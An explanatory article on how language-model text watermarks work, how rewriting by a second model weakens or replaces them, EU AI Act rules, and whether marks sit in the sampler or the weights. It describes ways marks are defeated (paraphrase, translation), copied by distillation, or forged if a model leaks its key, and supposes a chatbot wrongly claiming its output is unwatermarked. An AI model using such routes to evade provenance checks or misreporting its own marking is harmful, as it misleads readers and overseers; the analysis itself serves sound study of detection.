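# Whether AI models that watermark their output will also mark the text they rewrite

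## How a text watermark works and what happens when text is rewritten

A text watermark, or mark for short, is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices. It adds no visible or hidden characters to the text. Software with the right key (a number, secret in most schemes) can test a passage for the pattern and calculate how likely it is to occur by chance. Several major providers adopted text marking in 2026, when the European Union's AI Act began to require providers in its market to mark AI-generated content. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic gives that law as its reason for marking the text of new Claude models.

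Text often passes through more than one model. For example, a student may ask one chatbot for an essay and another to paraphrase it. Models also rewrite text that people wrote, as when a company asks a model to translate a press release. Paraphrasing, editing, translating and summarising are all forms of rewriting, and the model that does the rewriting is the rewriting model. Rewriting weakens any mark the text already had (the old mark). If the rewriting model marks its output, the rewritten text should carry a new mark. Whether anyone can prevent the new mark depends on which step of the writing process produces it.

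### From a random draw to a keyed draw

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it uses the prompt and its unfinished answer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software called the sampler then picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the answer, and the process repeats. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins by saying the weather is cold and needs one more adjective. "Overcast" and "grey" would both fit, and the sampler uses a random number to choose between them.

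Keyed sampling changes where that random number comes from. The sampler feeds the key and the last few tokens to a pseudorandom function, which always returns the same output for the same input. To anyone without the key, the outputs look random. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026 to describe the French company's own scheme, compares this to a run of coin flips generated from a secret seed. The flips look fair, but anyone who knows the seed can replay them, and an ordinary coin would match twelve in a row only about once in 4,100 tries.

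All of this happens in the sampler and leaves the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, unchanged. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* points out that a provider can therefore mark the output of an existing model without retraining it.

### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest scheme to analyse. At each step, the previous token seeds a random number generator, which puts a share γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list. The sampler then adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token before converting the scores into probabilities.

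How much that matters depends on how open the choice was. Take δ = 2 and two equally likely tokens, one green and one red: the green one now wins 88% of the time. But suppose the model gives 99% to a single token, say "Obama" after "Barack", and that token happens to be red. Even with every rival green, it still wins about 93% of the time. (Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a hard version that forbids red tokens outright. That version would simply block "Obama".)

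To check a text, the detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. With g green tokens among T, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is how many more green tokens the text has than a writer who didn't know the lists would be expected to produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that writer's count. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, such a writer would produce about 100 green tokens. If the detector counts 130, then z = 30/√50 ≈ 4.2, a score that about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would reach. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which gives a false positive rate (the share of unmarked texts wrongly reported as marked) of 3 in 100,000. They generated about 500 marked texts of 200 tokens with a small open model, and on average 159.5 of the tokens were green. The detection rate, the share of marked texts that the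 detector found, was 98.4%.

The formula assumes that each token's score is independent of the others, which is not quite true of real prose. A repeated phrase gets the same score each time, so a detector should count it only once. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) found in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* that even this may not be enough, because some word sequences are more common than others and a key may happen to favour the common ones. They tried 50 keys for each configuration, kept the best one, and then checked its false positive rate on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. Anyone relying on a stated false positive rate should ask for this kind of test on real text as well as the formula.

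### Marks that leave the probabilities alone

Green lists have a cost: they push the model towards words it would otherwise have chosen less often. The schemes that providers favour today avoid this, at least on average over all possible keys. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk from November 2022, when he was on leave at OpenAI. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, write out his rule, which the literature calls Gumbel-max. The key and the preceding tokens give every candidate token v a number R between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the token with the largest value of

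R_v^(1/p_v),

where p_v is the probability that the model gave to v. With a vocabulary of four tokens and made-up numbers, one step looks like this:

| Candidate | Probability p | Keyed number R | R^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| windy | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| wet | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The scheme chooses "overcast". "Wet" had a higher number, but the exponent lowers the scores of unlikely tokens more, by exactly enough that each token is chosen with the probability the model gave it. This works because the token with the largest R^(1/p) also has the smallest −ln(R)/p, which behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. Among several such events, each comes first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate. The rates add up to one, so over all possible keys "grey" is chosen 40% of the time, "overcast"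 30%, and so on down the list.

The detector recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). Unmarked text scores about 1 per token, and marked text scores more because the rule favoured high values of R. The calculation doesn't use the prompt or the token probabilities, which a detector rarely has. When one of Aaronson's readers asked, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, how detection could work without the prompt, he replied that this was in some sense the main technical problem his scheme had solved.

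Gumbel-max is deterministic once the key is fixed, so the same prompt always produces the same answer, and a repeated phrase can trap the model in a loop. Sander and colleagues at Meta avoid these problems by switching at random between two keys. Mistral draws one hidden set of keys for each request.

SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind scheme from which Anthropic derived its own, deals with the problem differently. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, call the method tournament sampling. The key and the last four tokens give each candidate several scores, every one of them 0 or 1, with one score for each round of a knockout contest. For three rounds the sampler draws eight entrants from the model's probabilities, repeats allowed. Say it draws three greys, three overcasts, one windy and one wet, with these scores:

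| Candidate | Probability | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Round 3 score | Chance of winning all three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| windy | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 |
| wet | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |

The sampler pairs the entrants at random. In round 1, two of the overcasts beat two of the greys. The third grey ties with wet, the third overcast ties with windy, and coin tosses send grey and windy through. In round 2, grey and windy each beat one of the remaining overcasts. Windy beats grey in the final and becomes the next token. A different draw of entrants could have produced a different winner, so the method keeps some variety between answers.

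Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, and actually running a contest that size would take about a billion entrants. The sampler can instead work directly on the probabilities. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) treats each round as a reweighting of the whole distribution. When scores are 0 or 1, each round multiplies a token's probability by 1 + s − G, where s is the token's score and G is the average score of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. In round 1 above, G is 0.5, so the probability of overcast rises from 0.3 to 0.45 and that of grey falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Three such steps give the last column of the table.

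The same expression shows why the method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Over all keys, s and G both average one half, so the multiplier averages exactly 1. This only works with two entrants per match. In a match of grey, grey and wet, wet wins more than a third of the time on average, because the two greys share one score and wet has only that score to beat. Dathathri and colleagues offer the three-entrant version as an option for a stronger mark with some loss of quality. For the two-entrant version, they compared roughly 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses, and the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by at most 0.02%, well within chance.

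The detector looks up the score of each token in the text and again takes the mean, which is close to one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

### What entropy and length allow

All of these schemes require the model to have more than one plausible next token. Entropy measures how much choice the model has, and it is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is. In a single tournament round, the winner's expected score is ½ + ¼d, where d is the chance that two draws from the model's probabilities give different tokens. In the weather example, d is 0.7 and the expected score is 0.675. If one token has a probability of 99%, d drops to about 0.02 and the expected score to 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected without a watermark. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia*, where "Mathematica" is the only right continuation, so the watermark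 cannot influence the choice.

A longer text can make up for a weak watermark signal, but slowly, because z grows only with the square root of the length. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a text with 65 green tokens out of 100, which would occur by chance about once in a thousand texts. A text with 130 out of 200 has the same share of green tokens but is roughly a hundred times less likely to occur by chance.

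For Gumbel-max, one formula covers both limits. Sander and colleagues show that the expected score of a marked text is at least T + (π²/6 − 1)H, where T is the number of tokens and H is their total entropy in natural-log units. An unmarked text scores T on average, with a standard deviation of √T. Suppose detection requires the expected marked score to be four standard deviations above chance. By the bound, the length needed quadruples when the entropy per token halves, from about 40 tokens at 1 unit per token (an even choice between two words is 0.69) to about 150 at half a unit. At a tenth of a unit, it is nearly 4,000.

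By Mistral's figures, its detector finds 91–95% of marked responses in freshly written text, at 256 tokens and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Those rates may not hold when a model rewrites existing text, because the source already fixes the names and figures and much of the order. A model asked to stay close to the source therefore has less choice per token than one writing freely. Better models may also leave less room for a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token. Fernandez and colleagues marked existing texts by having models rephrase them, and found that larger models kept the meaning better while smaller ones carried stronger marks.

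### One paragraph through a second model

Suppose provider A's model writes a news paragraph that begins, "The council voted on Tuesday to close the old bridge after engineers found cracks in two of its supports." A user asks provider B's model to paraphrase it, and the paraphrase begins, "On Tuesday councillors decided to shut the old bridge because an inspection had turned up cracks in two supports."

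Ten of the nineteen words in the new sentence also appear in the old one, but this overlap helps A's detector very little. If A uses a window of four tokens, each piece of evidence is a run of five tokens (the four that feed the key and the one that the sampler picked). The longest runs that the two sentences share are "the old bridge" and "cracks in two", so if each word is one token, none of the old evidence is left. "Bridge" is still there, but it now follows a different run of four words, so A's key gives it a new number unrelated to why A's sampler chose it.

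A watermark survives changes better with a shorter window. With a window of a single token, as in the basic green-list scheme, five of the eighteen word pairs survive. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), written with Google DeepMind, says that a longer window makes the mark easier to detect but less robust to changes. It also says that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. Aaronson had acknowledged to his audience in 2022 that a paraphrase by another AI would defeat detection.

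When B's model rewrites text that A's model watermarked, it chooses words of its own. It has little freedom over words like "Tuesday" or "bridge", but it can write "council members" for "councillors" or "close" for "shut", and B's sampler uses B's key at each of these choices. Over a whole paragraph, the choices accumulate into evidence of B's watermark. A detector with B's key may well find that new mark, while one with A's key will most likely find nothing. A single sentence would be too short for either detector.

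A model can mark the text it rewrites, and Fernandez and colleagues use one to do this on purpose. They split an existing text into chunks, have a model paraphrase each chunk with a keyed sampler, and test the result. The method works well on books and Wikipedia articles but much less well on computer code, where a paraphrase that changes too much breaks the program.

The new mark is stronger when the model rewords more of the text. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chooses every word, while a light proofread may leave too few of Claude's choices for the mark to be detected. Its detector also cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

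A watermark can also be designed to leave copied passages unmarked. SynthID-Text already skips the mark whenever the last four tokens have occurred earlier in the same response, so that a repeated phrase is not biased the same way twice. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) altered the reference code so that it also checks for those tokens in the prompt. With this change, an open Qwen model left passages it copied from the prompt unmarked but still marked passages it composed itself. The experiment shows that a sampler can separate copied text from new text, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude does this, and Desyatirikov does not claim that it does.

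### Two senses of the question

Users and providers may have different reasons for asking whether the second marking can be prevented. A user may want unmarked text and ask whether a cooperating provider's model, one that follows the shared rules on marking, can be made to rewrite text without adding a new mark. A provider may instead worry about marking a person's writing as AI-generated. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that has Claude clean up, translate or format a press release drafted by people, and gets it back with an AI signature.

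It is hard to treat human-written and machine-written sources differently, because both reach the rewriting model as text in a prompt, and the tokens and probabilities the sampler works on don't show who wrote the source. If a provider turns off the watermark for translations of human writing, anyone with a machine-written essay could get an unmarked translation by claiming to have written the essay. The provider could check the source for an existing watermark first, but its key detects only the provider's own watermark.

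## Deciding which rewritten texts should carry a mark

A provider that cannot tell who wrote a source text still has to decide what its model should do when asked to rewrite it. There are four possible rules. The model can always add its own mark. It can carry forward whatever the provider knows about the source's origin, so that the new text shows it too. It can withhold the mark from anything it rewrites, or it can refuse to rewrite the text.

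Some providers already track an image's origin through later edits. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), a user adds a Santa hat to a generated picture of a caterpillar. The file holds a signed record of the picture's origin, in an industry format called C2PA, and ChatGPT updates the record to show the edit. Plain text has nowhere to keep such a record. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, points out that all file-level metadata disappears when someone copies text from an application into an email.

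The mark itself can't record a text's history either, at least in the version of SynthID-Text that Google DeepMind published. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe that scheme as zero-bit, meaning that the detector returns only a score. Other schemes can carry a short message, such as a model version, by using the message to select the key. But to record that a source text came from provider A, provider B would first have to find A's mark in it, which requires A's key. If B then applied A's mark to words its own model had chosen, it would be forging that mark. For now, carrying provenance forward in text is practical only within a single provider.

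### Four rules and four cases

The example is again the news paragraph about the council and the old bridge. In some cases, a reporter wrote it and asks a model to proofread it or translate it into French. In others, provider A's model wrote it, and a user asks either A's model or provider B's to paraphrase it. The table gives the wrong conclusion a reader might draw in these cases after running both providers' detectors. It omits refusal because a refusal produces no new text to test.

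| Text | Always mark | Carry forward | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter's draft, proofread | Usually nothing found: "no model touched this". If a mark is found: "a model wrote this" | Nothing found: "no model touched this" | Nothing found: "no model touched this" |
| Reporter's draft, translated | Mark found: "a model wrote this story" | Nothing found: "a person chose these words" | Nothing found: "a person chose these words" |
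| A's text, paraphrased by A | A's mark found: "this is the original version" | A's mark found: "this is the original version" | Nothing found: "a person wrote this" |
| A's text, paraphrased by B | B's mark found: "the story came from B's model" | A's origin shown: "A's model chose these words" | Nothing found: "a person wrote this" |

Some of these mistakes are worse than others. If the model always marks, a positive result correctly shows that a model chose many of the words, but the reader may wrongly take it as evidence of who had the ideas. If the model withholds the mark, the two paraphrases of A's text look like human writing, which is the mistake marking is meant to prevent. Carrying provenance forward is the best rule for giving A credit (or blame) for the content, but it hides B's part, including any errors that B's model introduced. It also works only if the source is marked,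 because text from a model that doesn't mark its output would, once rewritten, look just like the reporter's draft.

Refusing to proofread or translate doesn't solve the problem, because a reporter who is turned away will try another provider, and what a detector then finds depends on that provider's rule. A provider could refuse only when the source is already marked. Provider A could do this for its own text, though it would sometimes turn away a person whose writing its detector had flagged by mistake. Provider B can't recognise A's text, so it would have to refuse every paraphrase or let A's text through. If B let it through, a reader who knew of the policy might take B's willingness to paraphrase as proof that the source was human.

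### What a detected mark proves

Anthropic always marks text that Claude rewrites, so its detector treats a translation or a heavy edit just like text that Claude wrote. According to Anthropic, its key can only be used to estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of the text. A detected mark means that the content "may have been processed by Claude", according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The ideas, the data and even an earlier version of the text may have come from someone else, and another person may have cut the text or added to it afterwards.

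A missing mark proves even less, because the text may be too short for a mark to be detected, another model may have paraphrased it, or it may come from a model that never marked its output.

Who did the editing also matters. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* contrasts light editing by Claude with light editing by a person. When Claude lightly edits a person's text, most of the words are still the person's, so there is little mark to find. Much of the mark survives when a person lightly edits Claude's text, because most of Claude's word choices remain. A detector would probably flag only the second text, even though both people could truthfully say they had worked on the text with Claude.

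A detector's error rates don't cover such mixed texts. Its false positive rate describes only text with no mark in it. If a detector flags the reporter's proofread draft because of Claude's corrections, the result isn't statistically a false positive, because Claude chose some of the words. But an editor who reads the result as "Claude wrote this" would be accusing the reporter falsely. Nemecek and colleagues found that no provider had published how often its detector flags human text that its model has edited. A provider could measure this easily, and anyone judging a marking convention should ask for the figure.

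Courts and regulators will also have to distinguish text that a model processed from text that it wrote. Edwards, a professor of law, expects marks to come up in disputes over copyright and consumer deception. She compares a mark to the record of a car's registered keeper, which is evidence of who was driving at the time of an accident but not proof.

### What EU law exempts

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to make synthetic text detectable and mark it in a machine-readable way. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a law firm's summary, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover. The Act exempts systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" and systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning.

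The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain where these exemptions end. Standard editing, such as correcting grammar or making minor stylistic improvements, prepares existing content for publication or distribution without generating anything new. An edit is no longer exempt if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". Summaries therefore need a mark, as do paraphrases that change "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor corrections.

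On this reading, the reporter's proofread draft needs no mark. Both paraphrases of A's text get the same treatment as a paraphrase of the reporter's own draft would, because the European Commission counts altering existing content, "whether synthetic or not", as manipulation. The need for a mark depends on how much the model changed. A text that still contains some of a person's own sentences can also qualify as synthetic.

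A paraphrase that rewords every sentence but keeps the meaning is harder to classify. It changes the style, and under the definition a material change of style is enough to end the exemption for standard editing. However, the example of paraphrasing mentions style, structure *and* meaning. The guidelines call for assessing case by case whether an alteration is substantial, which a provider could hardly do for millions of requests a day. They are also non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. The practical choice for a cautious provider is to mark all paraphrases.

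The Commission's draft of May 2026 treated translation as a "substantive change" that would trigger the duty to mark, according to *Does AI-Translated Content Need a Label Under the EU AI Act?*, a guide by the translation company Bluente. The final version lists "AI-generated translations of text" among the exempt examples, next to spellchecking, and the exemption applies regardless of who wrote the original. Nemecek and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that a text's existing mark does not survive translation. A user could therefore have a marked essay translated and lawfully get back an unmarked text. Any convention that copies the EU's exemption will also allow this.

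Providers may mark more text than the law requires, since, as Edwards observes, exempting text from marking does not forbid them from marking it. More than three weeks after the Commission exempted translations, Anthropic announced that it would mark them. Edwards finds it reasonable for a provider working at scale not to distinguish between text its model generated and text to which the model only contributed. She argues that marks would be almost useless if the law allowed them only on wholly generated text.

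The law does not require the carry-forward rule either. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers need not keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed, but the EU's voluntary Code of Practice has its own rule on keeping existing markings.

### The case against marking edited human text

OpenAI had a working text mark by 2024 but did not release it, and gave several reasons in an update that August. Translation or rewording by another model could defeat the mark. Even a low false positive rate would produce many errors. At 0.1%, a detector that checked a million unmarked texts would wrongly flag about a thousand. OpenAI's research also suggested that the mark could affect some groups more than others, for example by stigmatising AI as a writing tool for non-native English speakers.

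There was probably a commercial reason as well. Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted a news report on internal company documents. It said that nearly 30% of surveyed ChatGPT users would use it less if it marked its text and a rival didn't. In the same survey, 69% expected detection technology to lead to false accusations. Providers have less reason to fear losing users to unmarked rivals now that the EU requires marks from every provider in its market. Vappingo, an editing service, reports that on 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced its own text mark, textGrain, for eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU.

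The worry about stigma has outlasted the competitive one. It applies to press offices, as in the Axios example, and to fiction writers, some of whom fear for their reputations because many readers now object to machine-made writing. Edwards is unsympathetic and says that anyone whose reputation would be destroyed by a Claude mark should not use Claude at all. A novelist can follow that advice more easily than a researcher who has to publish in a second language.

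Ordinary AI detectors, which look for machine-like style and need no key, have wrongly flagged non-native writers more often, because a limited vocabulary makes text predictable. A watermark detector doesn't judge style. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) tested one on essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and the scores were well below the detector's threshold. So people who write in imperfect English without AI should be no more likely to be wrongly flagged than anyone else. OpenAI's concern was for people who do use AI to improve their English, and a detector that flagged them would be working correctly.

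### Does the mark thin out by itself?

The usual reply, which Anthropic also gives, is that the mark thins out by itself when the model changes few words.

This is right about short texts, but length works against it. In the green-list experiment of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, marked texts of 200 tokens had about 60 more green tokens than chance would give, or 0.3 per token. Suppose a model chooses only a share f of the tokens in a text of length T with that much freedom and copies the rest. The surplus is then 0.3fT, the standard deviation is ½√T, and the expected score is

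z ≈ 0.6 f √T.

A text of 200 tokens reaches their threshold of 4 only if the model chose nearly half of them. The share needed drops to 15% for an article of 2,000 tokens and less than 7% for a report of 10,000. Deployed models may well use weaker marks, which would raise all three figures. The share would still fall as the text gets longer, so a thorough proofread of a long report could leave a detectable mark.

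Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the reply directly in *Watermark in the Classroom*. They had two small open models with keyed samplers edit student essays of 250 to 400 words under seven different instructions, ranging from correcting only spelling and grammar to expanding the essay. For each result they calculated a p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high. In a sample of 200 essays, 4% had a p-value below 0.05 before editing, about what chance predicts. After the grammar-only edit, 25.5% did.

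A cut-off of 0.05 is lenient. At the 0.1% false positive rate that Mistral uses, the detector would flag fewer of these essays, and neither model in the experiment was Claude. But the result does show that "correct only the grammar" can leave a measurable mark on an essay of a page or so. (Small models may also change more than the user asked for.)

The mark was also stronger in essays by non-native speakers, because the models changed more of their text. Xie and colleagues simulated a class that allowed grammar correction. They set a single cut-off, based mostly on native speakers' essays, that was meant to flag 5% of the students who followed the rules, but it flagged about 12 to 13% of the non-native speakers who followed them. The reply is therefore weakest for non-native speakers, the group OpenAI was worried about.

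Their remedy is to change what the detector's score is compared with. A teacher who allows grammar correction collects n essays that had only that kind of help, and works out for each new essay

u = (1 + k) / (n + 1),

where k is the number of collected essays with a mark at least as strong as the new one's. With 50 collected essays, of which one has so strong a mark, u is 2/51, or about 0.04, and the teacher looks into the matter. If three do, u is about 0.08 and the teacher lets it go. In one trial this flagged 4.7% of the essays that followed the rules. With as few as 30 collected essays, it caught nearly all of those that a model had expanded. It was much worse at telling grammar correction from slightly heavier editing. The method also needs a detector that returns a score, and Nemecek and colleagues note that the public interfaces reduce the score to a verdict. A teacher would need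 a separate collection for each model that students might use, too.

None of this helps with translation, where the model replaces every word while the facts, the argument and the order of the story remain the person's. The source text limits the model's word choices, but a translation of ordinary length should still leave enough of them for the watermark to be detected. No cut-off could reliably separate the reporter's translated story from one the model made up from a short prompt.

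The strength of a mark depends on how many words the model chose, and for translation that number has almost nothing to do with how much the person contributed. If a Brazilian scientist writes an abstract in imperfect English and has Claude correct the grammar, the mark will probably be too faint to detect. If she writes it in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, the translation will carry the mark throughout. The science is hers in both cases, and she may have taken more care over the Portuguese.

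A convention could leave translations unmarked, as the EU allows, but machine-written text would then also go unmarked once translated. Marking translations and describing them properly seems better. A provider doesn't know who wrote the source, but it knows the user asked for a translation. A mark that can hold a short message could carry the word "translation", which would be true whoever the author was. This would require a longer minimum text, since the detector has to tell several possible messages apart. Without such a message, what readers learn about the text's origin depends on how the detector words its result. The European Commission asks for a readable statement of whether content is "AI-generated or manipulated", a phrase that covers both the scientist's abstract and a wholly invented one.

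## Choosing where the mark is applied, in the sampling step or in the model's weights

If provider B marks every paraphrase, a user might paste in the paragraph about the old bridge, ask B's model to reword it, and add "please don't watermark it". Whether that request has any effect depends on where the marking takes place. All the schemes described so far mark text in the sampler. A developer can instead train the mark into the model's weights, so that an ordinary sampler produces marked text. The developer can also train the model to follow a rule about marking, much as it would train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

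### In the sampler

If the sampler applies the mark, asking the model to leave it out won't remove it. The request may shift the model's probabilities a little, but the sampler applies the key to whatever probabilities come out. The model might reply "Here is an unwatermarked version" above a paraphrase that still carries the mark. Without the key, the model can't detect the pattern in its own earlier words, so a chatbot's statements about its own watermark aren't evidence either way. It may only be repeating its training data or the provider's instructions.

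Retraining the model doesn't affect a mark applied in the sampling step, because the sampler is separate from the weights. The sampler that Sander and colleagues built took 0.46 milliseconds to pick a token from a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary sampler. Computing the probabilities took about 62 milliseconds. A provider can therefore use the same sampler with every new model, adding almost no time, and can easily switch the mark off.

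When the mark is applied in the sampling step, whoever runs the sampler decides whether to use it. For Claude or Gemini, that is the provider or perhaps a cloud company hosting the model. Some sampling settings weaken the mark, as do requests for text that leaves little choice of words, but users don't have access to the key.

A person who downloads an open-weight model runs the sampling step themselves. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that such a user can sample from the model's own probabilities, which leaves the output unmarked. The user may do this unintentionally, because the software they choose may not support marking. A developer who wants downloaded models to mark their output therefore has to put the mark in the weights.

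### In the weights

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could learn to produce marked text by itself. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher was an ordinary model with a keyed sampler, and the student had to produce the same pattern without that sampler.

In the logit-based version, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. At position t in a training text, let q_t(v) be the probability of token v after the teacher's sampler has applied the key, and p_t(v) the probability that the student gives it. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

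L_logit = average over texts of Σ_t Σ_v q_t(v) ln( q_t(v) / p_t(v) ).

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

In the weather example, the probabilities were 0.4 for "grey", 0.3 for "overcast", 0.2 for "windy" and 0.1 for "wet". Suppose "overcast" and "wet" are on the green list and δ is 2. The teacher's probabilities become 0.62 for "overcast", 0.21 for "wet", 0.11 for "grey" and 0.06 for "windy". A student that still has the original probabilities has a loss of about 0.39 at this position. Training pushes its probability for "overcast" up towards 0.62, and from then on an ordinary random draw will pick green tokens more often. The training texts can be unmarked, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities and not from the words in the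 texts.

The sampling-based version needs only the teacher's finished text. The teacher writes a large number of marked passages, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text:

L_sampling = average over marked texts of Σ_t −ln p_t(x_t),

where x_t is the token that actually appears at position t. The student never sees the teacher's probabilities, and the two models can even have different vocabularies. So anyone who can collect enough of a provider's marked output could do this, with or without the provider's consent.

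Gu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, as both teacher and student. Each student trained for 5,000 steps and then wrote 5,000 continuations, each 200 tokens long, of news articles. The table gives the median p-value, which would be 0.5 for unmarked text.

| Mark | Window | Teacher with keyed sampler | Logit-based student | Sampling-based student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
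| Green lists, δ = 2 | none (one fixed list) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green lists, δ = 2 | 1 token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green lists, δ = 2 | 2 tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gumbel-max | 2 tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gumbel-max | 3 tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-max | 4 tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The students learned the short windows well and the long ones hardly at all. A pseudorandom function has no regularities to pick up, so a student can't work out the green list for one window from the list for another and has to memorise each one. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000 possible windows of one token, about a billion of two and about 10¹⁸ of four. Most never occur in practice, but those that do are still far too many to memorise.

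A student that can't tell the windows apart learns the average over all of them. For Gumbel-max, that average is the model's original probabilities, with no mark. This preserves the quality of the text but makes the mark hard to learn. More training helps. When Gu and colleagues trained the student for the two-token green lists five times longer, its median p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012. But SynthID-Text uses a window of four tokens, so the kind of mark that large providers now apply in the sampler is about the hardest to move into the weights.

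A learned mark has a clear advantage because it doesn't depend on how the user samples. If the user always takes the most probable token, a keyed random draw can't affect the choice, so it leaves no mark. The student with one-token green lists produced an even stronger mark under that setting, with a median p-value of 10⁻¹².

### Patterns that a network can compute

Later work mostly looks for patterns that suit a neural network instead of teaching it an arbitrary one. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, found that a student trained on green-list text used noticeably fewer green tokens than its teacher. The AUC, the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, fell from 0.99 to 0.84, and with a two-token window it was 0.54, hardly better than guessing. They therefore train the pattern along with the model. A small second network chooses which tokens to favour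 in each context, and training adjusts both networks until the model can follow those choices. The developer keeps the second network private and uses it as the detector.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, write the pattern straight into the model's last layer. That layer takes the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and turns it into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. They add to its weights a fixed matrix

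ΔW = G S P.

P rearranges the internal state to place contexts with similar meanings close together. S uses the result to choose from a limited set of green lists, usually blending several, and G boosts the tokens on those lists accordingly. The boost therefore depends on what the text is about rather than on its exact last few tokens.

The detector asks how much more likely the text is under the marked model than under the original:

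score = (1/T) Σ_t ln( p_marked(x_t) / p_original(x_t) ).

On Llama 2 7B, this method detected at least 99.9% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. But the detector has to run the full model, and no formula gives its false positive rate, because the typical score of unmarked text varies with who or what wrote it. A provider would have to measure the rate separately for each kind of text. The developer must also keep the original weights secret, because anyone who had them could subtract them from the published weights to get ΔW. For the same reason, a developer can't use the method on a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

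### As a rule the model follows

The third option is to teach the model a rule such as "mark whatever you rewrite" and rely on it to apply the mark. A model could learn what the rule means and still be unable to follow it.

For each candidate token, the sampler in Sander and colleagues' scheme multiplies the token's ID number, the IDs of the preceding tokens and the key by large prime numbers, adds up the results and scrambles the bits. There are usually about 200 candidates left at each step, so a model doing this unaided would need about 200 exact calculations with very large numbers in the single pass through the network that produces one token. Even a small error would give an unrelated result. The experiments with long windows show that training on examples doesn't solve this problem.

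The calculation is possible with enough time. Gu and colleagues remark that a person could write marked text by following the algorithm by hand. A model that can run code could draft a paragraph, score it with a script and swap synonyms until the score is high enough. But the script needs the key, and if the model can read the key, a user may be able to get the model to reveal it and then use it to forge the mark.

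A model can adopt a stylistic habit when instructed to. In *Watermarking Language Models through Language Models* (2024), one model writes an instruction that leads a second model to put subtle, consistent patterns into its text. The instruction shifts the second model's token probabilities as any prompt does, without direct edits to the weights or raw scores. Such a habit is a weak basis for a convention because some human writers will share it, so no formula gives the false positive rate, and because a further instruction from the user might cancel it.

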